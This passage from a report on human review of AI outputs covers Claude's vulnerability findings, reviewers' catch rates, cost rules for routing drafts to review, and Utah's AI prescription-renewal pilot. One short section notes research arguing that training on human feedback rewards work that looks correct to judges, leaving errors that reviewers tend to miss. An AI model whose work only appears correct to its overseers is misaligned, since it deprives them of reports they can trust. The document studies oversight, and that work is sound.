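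That is reassuring, but the test would miss some copying. If PreA's diagnosis was the one the doctor would have reached anyway, the note looks the same whether the doctor copied it or worked it out. PreA and the doctor agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of the cases the researchers compared, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. The doctors also went on to question each patient for about three minutes. A reviewer at a screen can't do this, and a wrong report is easier to reject when the patient is there to contradict it.

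### Software flaws found by Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws that attackers could exploit. Six outside security firms check findings before they reach the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers and already receive many worthless AI-written reports. A reviewer reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and looks for an existing fix, then writes the report to the maintainers.

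Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers errors that a 2026 model made during real work, none of them deliberately inserted. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The review therefore changed the result for 658 findings, more than a third, mostly by lowering the severity rating.

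Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. This partly answers a complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an early critique, that the public did not know how often the model flagged sound code. But the firms had reviewed only about one in six of the 37,966 candidates, and severe ones take priority, so the rest may contain more false alarms.

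The 94.2% figure also measures the model's accuracy, not the reviewers'. Calculating the reviewers' catch rate would require knowing how many false findings they approved. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it.

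Maintainers provide a partial check on Claude's severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted the share of valid findings, because Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known issue or when someone edits its details, and fixes take time.

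*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, describes a case in which a project's own experts checked a model's findings. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of review, the curl security team confirmed only one. Three were false positives, and Garrity adds that the other was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to compare with 6,376, but curl's developers know what their code is supposed to do, and an outside firm may not.

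Of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November, 3,225 (63%) went out without the firms' independent check. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, but the dashboard lists that as only one of the circumstances in which this happens. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that every report "generally reflects" a finding that a human researcher has confirmed, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% figure.

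The pressure to skip the check is understandable. Anthropic says human triage limits how fast it can disclose flaws, and attackers can still find a flaw while it waits for review. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Reviewers of bug reports have a great advantage over doctors because they can run the code and see whether it crashes. A false report fails that test even if it is well written. Severity can't be tested this way, and it is where ratings from the model, the firms and the maintainers differ most.

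### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers usually can't test a text by running it, so they have to judge it by reading. People often take hesitation, clumsy wording or gaps in an argument as signs that a writer is unsure, but language models write false statements as smoothly as true ones. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, distinguishes "fluency bias", the tendency to believe well-written text whether or not it is accurate, from automation bias. The distinction is useful because a reviewer who doesn't particularly trust machines can still be misled by good writing.

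Training may make AI errors harder for expert reviewers to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI-generated research, argues that training a model on human feedback rewards it for work that looks correct to human judges, so the mistakes that remain are the ones those judges tend to overlook. It adds that a model's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so a reviewer who has learned where trainees go wrong may check for the wrong mistakes.

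#### Omissions

A reviewer can catch an invented court case by looking it up, but nothing in a draft shows that a relevant case is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, concludes that a lawyer can find such an omission only by redoing the research, so reviewing the draft "cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". It cites a New York judge who called AI-assisted filings that ignore controlling decisions a major problem.

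*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in those audits.

Yet doctors may not be especially bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. One likely reason is that the signs of the child's illness were in the message, so a doctor who read it carefully could notice that the reply ignored them. A lawyer, by contrast, has no page that lists every relevant precedent. The claim in *From Process to Evidence* therefore seems right for legal research but too strong for a reply to a short message, where the reviewer can read the whole source in a minute.

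Fox and colleagues found that AI models often miss omissions when they check medical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and asked models to score both notes in each pair. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions didn't help. The models improved only when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, they flagged 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of sound ones.

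A clinic that adds a second model to its pre-release review shouldn't expect it to detect that a blood pressure drug is missing from a draft if it is only told to find mistakes. The model could first list every drug in the record, then check the draft for each one. Doctors could use a similar method by noting what a reply has to cover before they read the draft, though Fox and colleagues tested it only on models.

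#### Time and trust

O'Kane and colleagues report a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. The specialists in the PreA trial spent 15 seconds on each report. Neither study randomly assigned some reviewers to work faster than others, so the results don't show how many more errors reviewers miss when they have less time.

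Reviewers also decide what to skip. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health workers at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used AI tools for documentation at least weekly. These users said they checked about 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% said they had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those with more trust in the tools checked less. People probably overstate how much they check, but even by their own account, about 30% of outputs went into the record without a full reading. If errors are spread evenly across outputs, line-by-line checks of only 70% of them can catch at most about 70% of the errors.

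#### Rare errors

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

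Experts can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. After a long run of normal images, people tend to stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something.

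The size of the effect may differ for drafts, since reading a draft differs from searching an image. Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect, and wrote that the many correct drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a decline in attention over time. But 22% of their drafts were wrong. If a clinic's model makes a serious error in one draft out of 200, a doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day will see one about every two weeks, and may be less alert than the doctors in the experiment.

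The effect also complicates testing reviewers with planted errors. A clinic that adds many wrong drafts to the queue in one month makes errors unusually common, so it will probably measure a higher catch rate than its doctors achieve in a normal month. Planting errors at a lower rate gives a more accurate figure, but collecting enough of them takes longer.

### Inserted errors and newer models

Most of these experiments provide little evidence of how often reviewers would catch the errors of current systems. Qazi et al. and Dratsch et al. chose which outputs would be wrong and how. This is a sound way to study how reviewers respond to wrong outputs, but the chosen errors may be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes by itself, and they are certainly more frequent. The experiments also used old models. PreA ran on a small version of GPT-4, AMIE on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Qazi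 trials on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, all of which labs have since replaced with stronger models.

A better model could easily lower the catch rate, because it makes fewer of the obvious errors that any doctor would notice and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Fewer errors can still reach patients. Suppose an old model gets 200 of 1,000 drafts wrong and doctors catch about a third of the errors. They stop 67 and release 133. If a new model gets 10 wrong and doctors catch only one, they release 9. Patients are far safer, but the doctors have read 1,000 drafts to stop one error.

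### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

Reviewers can also add errors by changing correct outputs, and this risk grows as models improve. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, either because they didn't ask it the right questions or because they didn't believe its answers.

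Whether a review reduces errors depends on three rates. If *e* is the share of outputs that the model gets wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, the share of wrong outputs after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. This requires *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that contain errors, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs when a reviewer catches 30% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs.

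| Wrong before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

A reviewer whose performance stays the same goes from useful to harmful once the model's error rate falls below about 6%. Something like this may have happened in the g-AMIE trial, where the reviewers' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

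The formula gives every error equal weight, which is often unfair to the reviewer. A doctor who prevents one fatal dose and makes twenty replies slightly less accurate has done more good than harm. A clinic should therefore compare how serious the changes are as well as how many there are.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can also know things that the model doesn't. To explain the two heart measurements, the cardiologist needed only to know that the patient had been treated between them, and didn't have to be a better diagnostician than AMIE. The same is true of the doctor who remembers that the dizzy patient can't get to a pharmacy. Reviewers can keep contributing in this way as models improve, until someone gives the model access to the missing information.

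Checking an AI's output can be much easier than producing it. Few of the people who reproduce a flaw that Claude found could have found it themselves, but they can confirm it by running the code. A reviewer who couldn't write a piece of legal or medical advice can still confirm that a quoted statute exists or that a dose is within the printed limits. But when a diagnosis depends on weighing many uncertain signs, checking it is nearly as hard as making it, and weaker reviewers help least in these cases.

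One way to limit the damage is to prevent a reviewer from overwriting the output without a colleague's involvement. A doctor who disagrees with the model could hold the draft and send it to a colleague, with the reason. If the model is usually right, most second opinions will agree with it, and the correct outputs will survive. The reviewer can still stop an error, but some patients will wait longer. To satisfy Anthropic's policy, the colleague, or the two doctors together, would need the authority to change the recommendation.

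The order of work may also matter. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view before consulting the system and then look into any disagreement. A doctor who reads the model's diagnosis first can hardly avoid being influenced by it. But forming a view first means redoing most of the work, and a doctor with a hundred drafts to review won't have time.

Expert review also requires doctors to keep a skill that they use less and less. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, doctors who review a model's output will slowly lose the skill they need to correct it, unless they regularly handle some cases without the model.

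## Deciding which outputs to review, and when to review fewer

A doctor who catches only a third of the errors in a model's drafts can still be worth her time if the errors are serious enough. Suppose *e* is the chance that an output is wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss from a wrong output that nobody can recover after release. A review then prevents an average loss of *e* × *c* × *L*, so it is worth doing if

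*ecL* > *R* + *D*,

where *R* is the cost of the review and *D* is the cost of the delay.

*L* leaves out anything that can be fixed later, such as an overcharge that the clinic refunds. *D* has to include the wait for correct drafts, because the clinic doesn't know in advance which drafts are correct.

### Two drafts with the same error rate

Suppose 3% of the clinic's drafts about medicines and 3% of its drafts about bills are wrong. Most wrong drafts about medicines do no harm, but a few put someone in hospital, and the unrecoverable loss averages $6,000 per wrong draft. For bills, it averages $60. A check costs $10 of a doctor's time, and the wait costs the patient $5. The doctor catches a third of the errors, about as many as in the experiment on drafted replies.

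| | Medicines | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | One third | One third |
| Unrecoverable loss per error | $6,000 | $60 |
| Average loss that a review prevents | $60 | $0.60 |
| Cost of review and delay | $15 | $15 |
| Net value of a review | $45 | −$14.40 |

At this error rate, review pays only if the unrecoverable loss is more than $1,500. If a better review screen raised the catch rate to two thirds, this threshold would fall to $750, and the clinic would have reason to review more kinds of draft.

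If reviewers also spoil a share *f* of the correct outputs, at a loss of *S* each, the rule becomes

*ecL* > *R* + *D* + (1 − *e*)*fS*.

Suppose the doctor spoils 2% of the sound drafts about medicines, usually by making them vaguer, and each spoiled draft costs $500. That lowers the value of each review by $9.70, to $35.30. If *S*, the cost of each spoiled draft, is above about $2,300, the clinic does better releasing the drafts unreviewed. If the doctor's mistakes were as harmful as the model's, she would do almost twice as much damage as she prevented.

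A real clinic will struggle to put a price on a fall. It often doesn't need an exact figure, because without spoiled drafts, the medicine drafts would pass the test even if the true loss were a third of the estimate.

### Rejecting and deferring

Engineers first worked on this problem for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed a machine with a "reject option", which lets it leave a smudged letter to a person. The machine should reject a letter whenever the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

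The clinic's rule gives a similar threshold. If we ignore spoiled drafts, the clinic should hold a draft when the chance of an error is above (*R* + *D*)/*cL*, which is 0.75% for medicines and 75% for bills. If the doctor caught every error, the thresholds would be 0.25% and 25%. Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, so it doesn't account for a person who handles some cases badly.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) addressed that gap in *Predict Responsibly*. They trained models to "learn to defer", which means deciding whether to hand over a case based partly on the human decision-maker's accuracy and bias. A model should keep a case that is hard for it if the human is likely to do worse. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the simulated humans were biased or inconsistent.

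Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system that defers some cases to an expert, using past cases that include the expert's answers. One part of the system makes predictions and another decides when to defer, and the two learn together. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the method finds the best possible division of work between the system and the expert. The researchers tested it on tasks including image recognition, with simulated experts who knew only some of the categories.

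A clinic can't apply these methods directly. It would need thousands of drafts with a record of what its doctors decided, and few clinics have that. Also, when a model defers, the expert decides the case instead, whereas a doctor reviewing a draft reads the model's answer first and may adopt its mistake. Her accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor estimate of how often she would catch the model's mistakes.

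### Newer methods for choosing what to review

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that label online content as harmful or harmless. They trained a small second model to predict whether each label was correct. This second model used the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible labels, the language model's reported confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. Labels that scored below a threshold went to a person for review. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised the combined cost of reviews and missed errors on cases held back from training, then tested it on a separate set.

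In tests on models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, this method balanced accuracy and cost better than any single measure of uncertainty. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse because it inflated their confidence.

The savings depend on generous assumptions. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error and assumed that reviewers correct every wrong label they see. If reviewers caught only a third of wrong labels, a review would save at most 33% of the cost of an error on average, which is less than the review costs, so even a label that was certainly wrong wouldn't be worth reviewing. Their formula also counts the benefit of review twice, because it adds a loss for each missed error and subtracts the loss avoided for each caught one. They estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose,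 but when the error is in a diagnosis or an eviction, most of the loss falls on someone else. A company that counted only its own losses would review far too little.

A company with too few reviewers also has to decide which outputs they should see first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for ranking outputs by more than their chance of being wrong. It multiplies that chance by how easily someone could correct the answer and by how much harm it could do, then divides by the cost of the review. A doubtful figure that a reviewer can look up in a table may therefore come before an answer that is more likely to be wrong but harder to correct.

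One test compared ranking answers by risk with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Both rankings selected almost only wrong answers, but the source material was enough to correct about 43 of the errors selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by review value. The share of wrong answers left uncorrected was 88.1% with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

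The test involved no human reviewers. The researchers assigned each type of error scores for harm and ease of correction, and counted an error as fixed if the source contained the right answer. Their ranking never selected answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and it left more harm unreviewed when they weighted errors by severity. It also didn't count the benefit of stopping an answer that nobody could correct. That is much of the benefit of review before release, because a doctor who can't work out the right dose can still keep the wrong one from the patient. A clinic could use the formula but replace ease of correction with the chance that the doctor notices the error.

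In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) choose which parts of a single case a human should review. They split the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had a language model score all ten. Their rule for adding human review favours aspects where human judgements vary in ways the model's scores don't track, and where that variation affects the final result. If the model scores every paper one point too high on clarity, for example, human review of clarity adds little, because subtracting a point corrects the error.

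Human judgements on three aspects of a paper predicted reviewers' overall scores almost as well as judgements on all ten, in a test on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Choosing the aspects that mattered most to the result, or those where the model and humans disagreed most, worked much worse. However, software extracted the human judgements from published reviews, so they were closely tied to the scores they were meant to predict. Tan and colleagues acknowledge their figures are probably optimistic.

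If something similar holds for medical drafts, the clinic could ask its doctor to check only the list of medicines and the test results, and to skip the tone and general advice. That might cut a four-minute check to two minutes, which lowers *R* for every draft, but any errors in the unchecked parts would reach the patient.

### Category or confidence

Routing by category holds every output of a certain kind for review, such as any draft that changes a dose. Routing by confidence holds the outputs that seem doubtful, based on the model's own confidence scores or a second model's predictions of the first model's errors.

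Suppose the clinic has 1,000 drafts a day, 200 about medicines and 800 about bills, and time to review 200. If 3% of each kind are wrong, 6 medicine drafts and 24 billing drafts contain errors. If the clinic holds all the medicine drafts, the doctor catches two of the six errors and prevents $12,000 of loss. Suppose it instead holds the 200 drafts with the lowest confidence, and these include two thirds of the errors of each kind. She then catches six or seven errors but prevents only about $8,300 of loss, because most of those errors concern bills.

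The clinic could fix that by setting a separate threshold for each kind of draft, but this wouldn't fix confident errors. A model's score tends to fall when the evidence it has read conflicts. If the model overlooked the dizzy patient's second drug, it found no conflict, and its draft could score as highly as a sound one. The doctor never sees these errors. If they make up a quarter of the total, a catch rate of one third on the rest becomes one quarter overall. Raising the threshold doesn't help much until the clinic is reviewing nearly everything.

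Confident errors also make the rule look better than it is. Because the clinic reviews only doubtful drafts, it finds errors only among them and may conclude that the score works.

The clinic can use confidence scores to send additional drafts to review, such as a billing reply with an unusually low score, or to decide which medicine drafts the doctor reads first. But a high score is a poor reason to release a change of dose that the doctor hasn't read. Bachar and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found the confidence that models report to be unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the question.

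That is one reason for labs to write their policies around categories. None of the three labs' rules exempts an output from review because the model scored it as certain. A category also means the same thing for every customer and every model, while a score of 0.9 may correspond to a 2% error rate in one product and 20% in another. A clinic can apply a category before the model has written anything, and an auditor can later check whether the clinic did so. Categories also send many sound drafts to reviewers, which is why the labs' lists have so many exceptions.

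### Queues and random checks

The delay depends on how many drafts the clinic holds for review. A doctor who averages four minutes a draft can check 15 an hour. If 12 arrive each hour, the simplest queueing model (random arrivals and checks of varying length) gives an average wait of 16 minutes before she starts on a draft. If 14 arrive, the average wait is 56 minutes. At 15 or more, the queue keeps growing.

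Those two extra drafts an hour therefore delay everyone else's by 40 minutes. A draft that barely passes the cost test may fail once the clinic counts the waiting it causes, so a busy clinic needs a stricter rule for what it holds. It should also decide in advance what to do when the queue gets too long. Offering some patients an appointment instead of drafting replies to their questions is better than having the doctor read faster, which lowers the catch rate, or releasing drafts unread, which defeats the purpose of holding them.

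The clinic needs to check a random sample of the replies it releases without review. If it sends out 800 billing replies a day and randomly selects 2% of them, a doctor can check those 16 in about an hour, or roughly 350 a month. The sample has to be random because checking only complaints or low-scoring replies would miss confident errors that patients didn't notice. The clinic can use these checks to test whether its estimate of *e* is right for the drafts that nobody otherwise reads. They help patients who received wrong replies only if someone can still correct the errors.

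If the checker misses errors, the estimated error rate will be too low. If 3% of the replies are wrong and the doctor notices a third of the errors, she will estimate from her sample that 1% are wrong. With only 16 replies a day, the clinic has time for a slower method, such as having a second person answer the question from the record before looking at the model's reply.

### How many clean cases are enough

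A clinic that finds no errors for several months will want to review less. How much it can conclude depends on how many cases it reviewed. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 250 cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. In a service with 100,000 outputs a year, that limit would allow up to 1,200 wrong outputs a year.

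The calculation assumes that the reviewers noticed every error. If they noticed only a third of them, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 3.6%. It also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases, but patients who sign up first for a new service may be younger and healthier than those who join later. The result applies only to the system that produced those cases, so a new model or new instructions weaken the evidence.

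For the medicine drafts, the clinic can stop reviewing if the error rate is below 0.75%. Showing that the rate is this low takes 400 cases in which the doctor finds no error if she catches every error, and 1,200 if she catches a third of them. The number of cases needed becomes impractical as the loss from an error grows. If an error cost $1 million on average, the clinic would need about 67,000 cases without an error even with perfect reviewers, so it would have to rely on other evidence, such as hard limits on what the model may do.

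In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class towards another. The same caution applies in a clinic, where a thousand good replies about bills are very little evidence of how well the model answers questions about blood pressure tablets.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has been testing this approach on real patients since January 2026. The state can suspend certain rules for a company testing new technology, and did so for Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

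The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces doctors' review of the AI system's prescription renewals in three phases. Doctors review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In every phase, the system must refer complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

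Under the original terms, 250 patients would have covered the whole list of medicines, or little more than one patient per drug. The state later changed this, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Deseret News (2026) reported nine groups.

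This is a clear improvement, but the groups are broad. The group for preventing blood clots includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger drug that can cause serious bleeding. If 240 of the 250 renewals were for aspirin and ten were for apixaban, and all were sound, the error rate for apixaban could still be as high as about 26%. The state could require a minimum number of cases for each of the riskier drugs.

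#### Results

The state published figures for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

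The 97% figure is lenient because it counts a renewal as sound if either doctor approved it. A cautious test would require a closer look if either objected. Doctors disagree with one another, so some of the 9% were probably good renewals. But automation bias can also lead doctors to agree with the AI, and these doctors worked for Doctronic.

Later figures were less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation published by the public radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Two doctors both disagreed with the AI in 13 of the reviewed renewals that raised safety concerns. Those 13 are more than 2% of the reviewed renewals if doctors reviewed fewer than 600, and 0.6% of all 2,317 requests. The rule of three requires zero errors, so it doesn't apply to the pilot as a whole. If only completed renewals count towards the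 threshold of 250, at most two of the nine groups could have reached it by the end of September.

A disagreement over safety doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed. Doctronic says its results show no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and described the disagreements so far as carrying, at most, minor to moderate risk. But doctors were still approving every renewal, so the absence of harm mostly reflects the AI and the doctors together and doesn't show what would have happened without the doctors' review.

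The agreement lists measures such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but doesn't say how high they must be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's five-month results would have missed the 98% threshold, whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure. Even if Legion meets both thresholds, its true disagreement rate could be higher than they allow. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, and nine in 1,000 with up to about 1.6%.

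#### Criticism and the state's answer

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had heard about only after it began. They argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. State officials refused, saying the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

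That answer was reasonable for the first phase, but the board also worried about what came next. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's data. Another critic, quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to produce usable long-term evidence.

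The most serious criticism is that the system may lack medical data it needs. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that it has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests. The system asks patients whether they have had the tests they need, and it checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. But a patient may not know that a result was abnormal. The researchers concluded that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This is another example of the problem of confident errors, and doctors can't solve it by reviewing more cases if they see only what the AI has gathered.

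The state considered requiring access to patients' records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew without contact with the patient. If so, the pilot may be no worse than ordinary care. A patient who can't get a renewal may also run out of a drug she needs. That risk makes *D* large and is a good argument for a faster service. It is a weaker argument for faster renewal of drugs that depend on blood tests, which the state could leave under full review while it released the others.

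Reviewing renewals afterwards makes sense for many of these medicines. A doctor who notices a day later that a patient shouldn't have another 90 days of a cholesterol drug can usually phone the patient before the drug does any damage. The same delay could be dangerous with a blood thinner. The agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews, although the Utah Department of Commerce told the board they would happen "soon after" each prescription. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

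The last phase could be slow to detect a problem. If one group had 300 renewals a month, a 5% to 10% sample would cover 15 to 30 of them. With an error rate of 1%, a month's sample would have a 14% to 26% chance of including at least one wrong renewal, and the doctor might still miss the error.

Doctronic may also change the system between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. Utah's AI office said it wasn't in a hurry to see the system become less cautious. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny, according to TechTarget. If Doctronic does loosen the system, the cases that justified less review will have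 come from an older version, and the additional renewals the new version approves will be ones the older version would have sent to a doctor. Doctors should review all of those additional renewals before the state counts the earlier results in the new version's favour.

Utah has continued to approve such projects, including three more that Vaidya (2026) reported in October in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. These could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state now describes stricter conditions for pilots that diagnose and treat patients. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first, and the company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases and no failures to stop when the rules required it. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full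 review. The clinic could adopt a similar rule for its own drafts, so that one serious error in a random check returns that kind of draft to the doctor's queue until someone has found the cause.

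## Where law and professional rules call for human review

The law has already settled some of the clinic's routing questions, so the clinic can't decide all of them by comparing costs. A few laws require a licensed person to approve an output before it takes effect. More often, the law lets the deployer choose whether to have a person review the output, and lifts some other duty, such as adding a warning label, if someone does. Some newer laws let an output take effect without review but give the person it harmed the right to ask for human review afterwards. Lawyers also have a professional duty to check what they file, and courts fine those who don't.

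### Laws that require review before an output takes effect

The clearest example is Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids licensed therapists to let AI generate "therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without review and approval". The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done.

In Illinois, a counsellor may use a model to draft a twelve-week plan for a client with panic attacks if she reviews and approves the plan before using it. She may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or hold a therapeutic conversation directly with the client, even with her approval. A company therefore couldn't make a therapy chatbot lawful there by paying a counsellor to read the transcripts.

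The Act defines a client's consent in detail, specifying for example that hovering over a notice or closing it doesn't count, but it doesn't define "review" or "approval". A counsellor who approves a plan after reading only its first line can therefore at least argue that she complied. The Act also doesn't specify when the therapist must approve a plan. The sensible reading is that the plan mustn't affect the client's treatment until she has approved it, because the literal reading, that the model mustn't generate a plan until it has been reviewed, is impossible to follow. It is also unclear whether these limits bind a psychiatrist, because the definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians.

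The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires human review of some health insurers' decisions. It amended the state's health and insurance codes with effect from 1 January 2025. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that a licensed professional must make an individual determination for each health plan member, and that software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* adds that the professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records.

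This rule is stronger than the one in Illinois because it specifies what the reviewer has to consider. If an insurer's model recommends refusing a knee operation, a nurse who sees only the recommendation can't lawfully confirm it. The reviewer must also be competent in the clinical issue, so a dermatologist would be a doubtful choice for the knee case. But the law sets no minimum time for a review.

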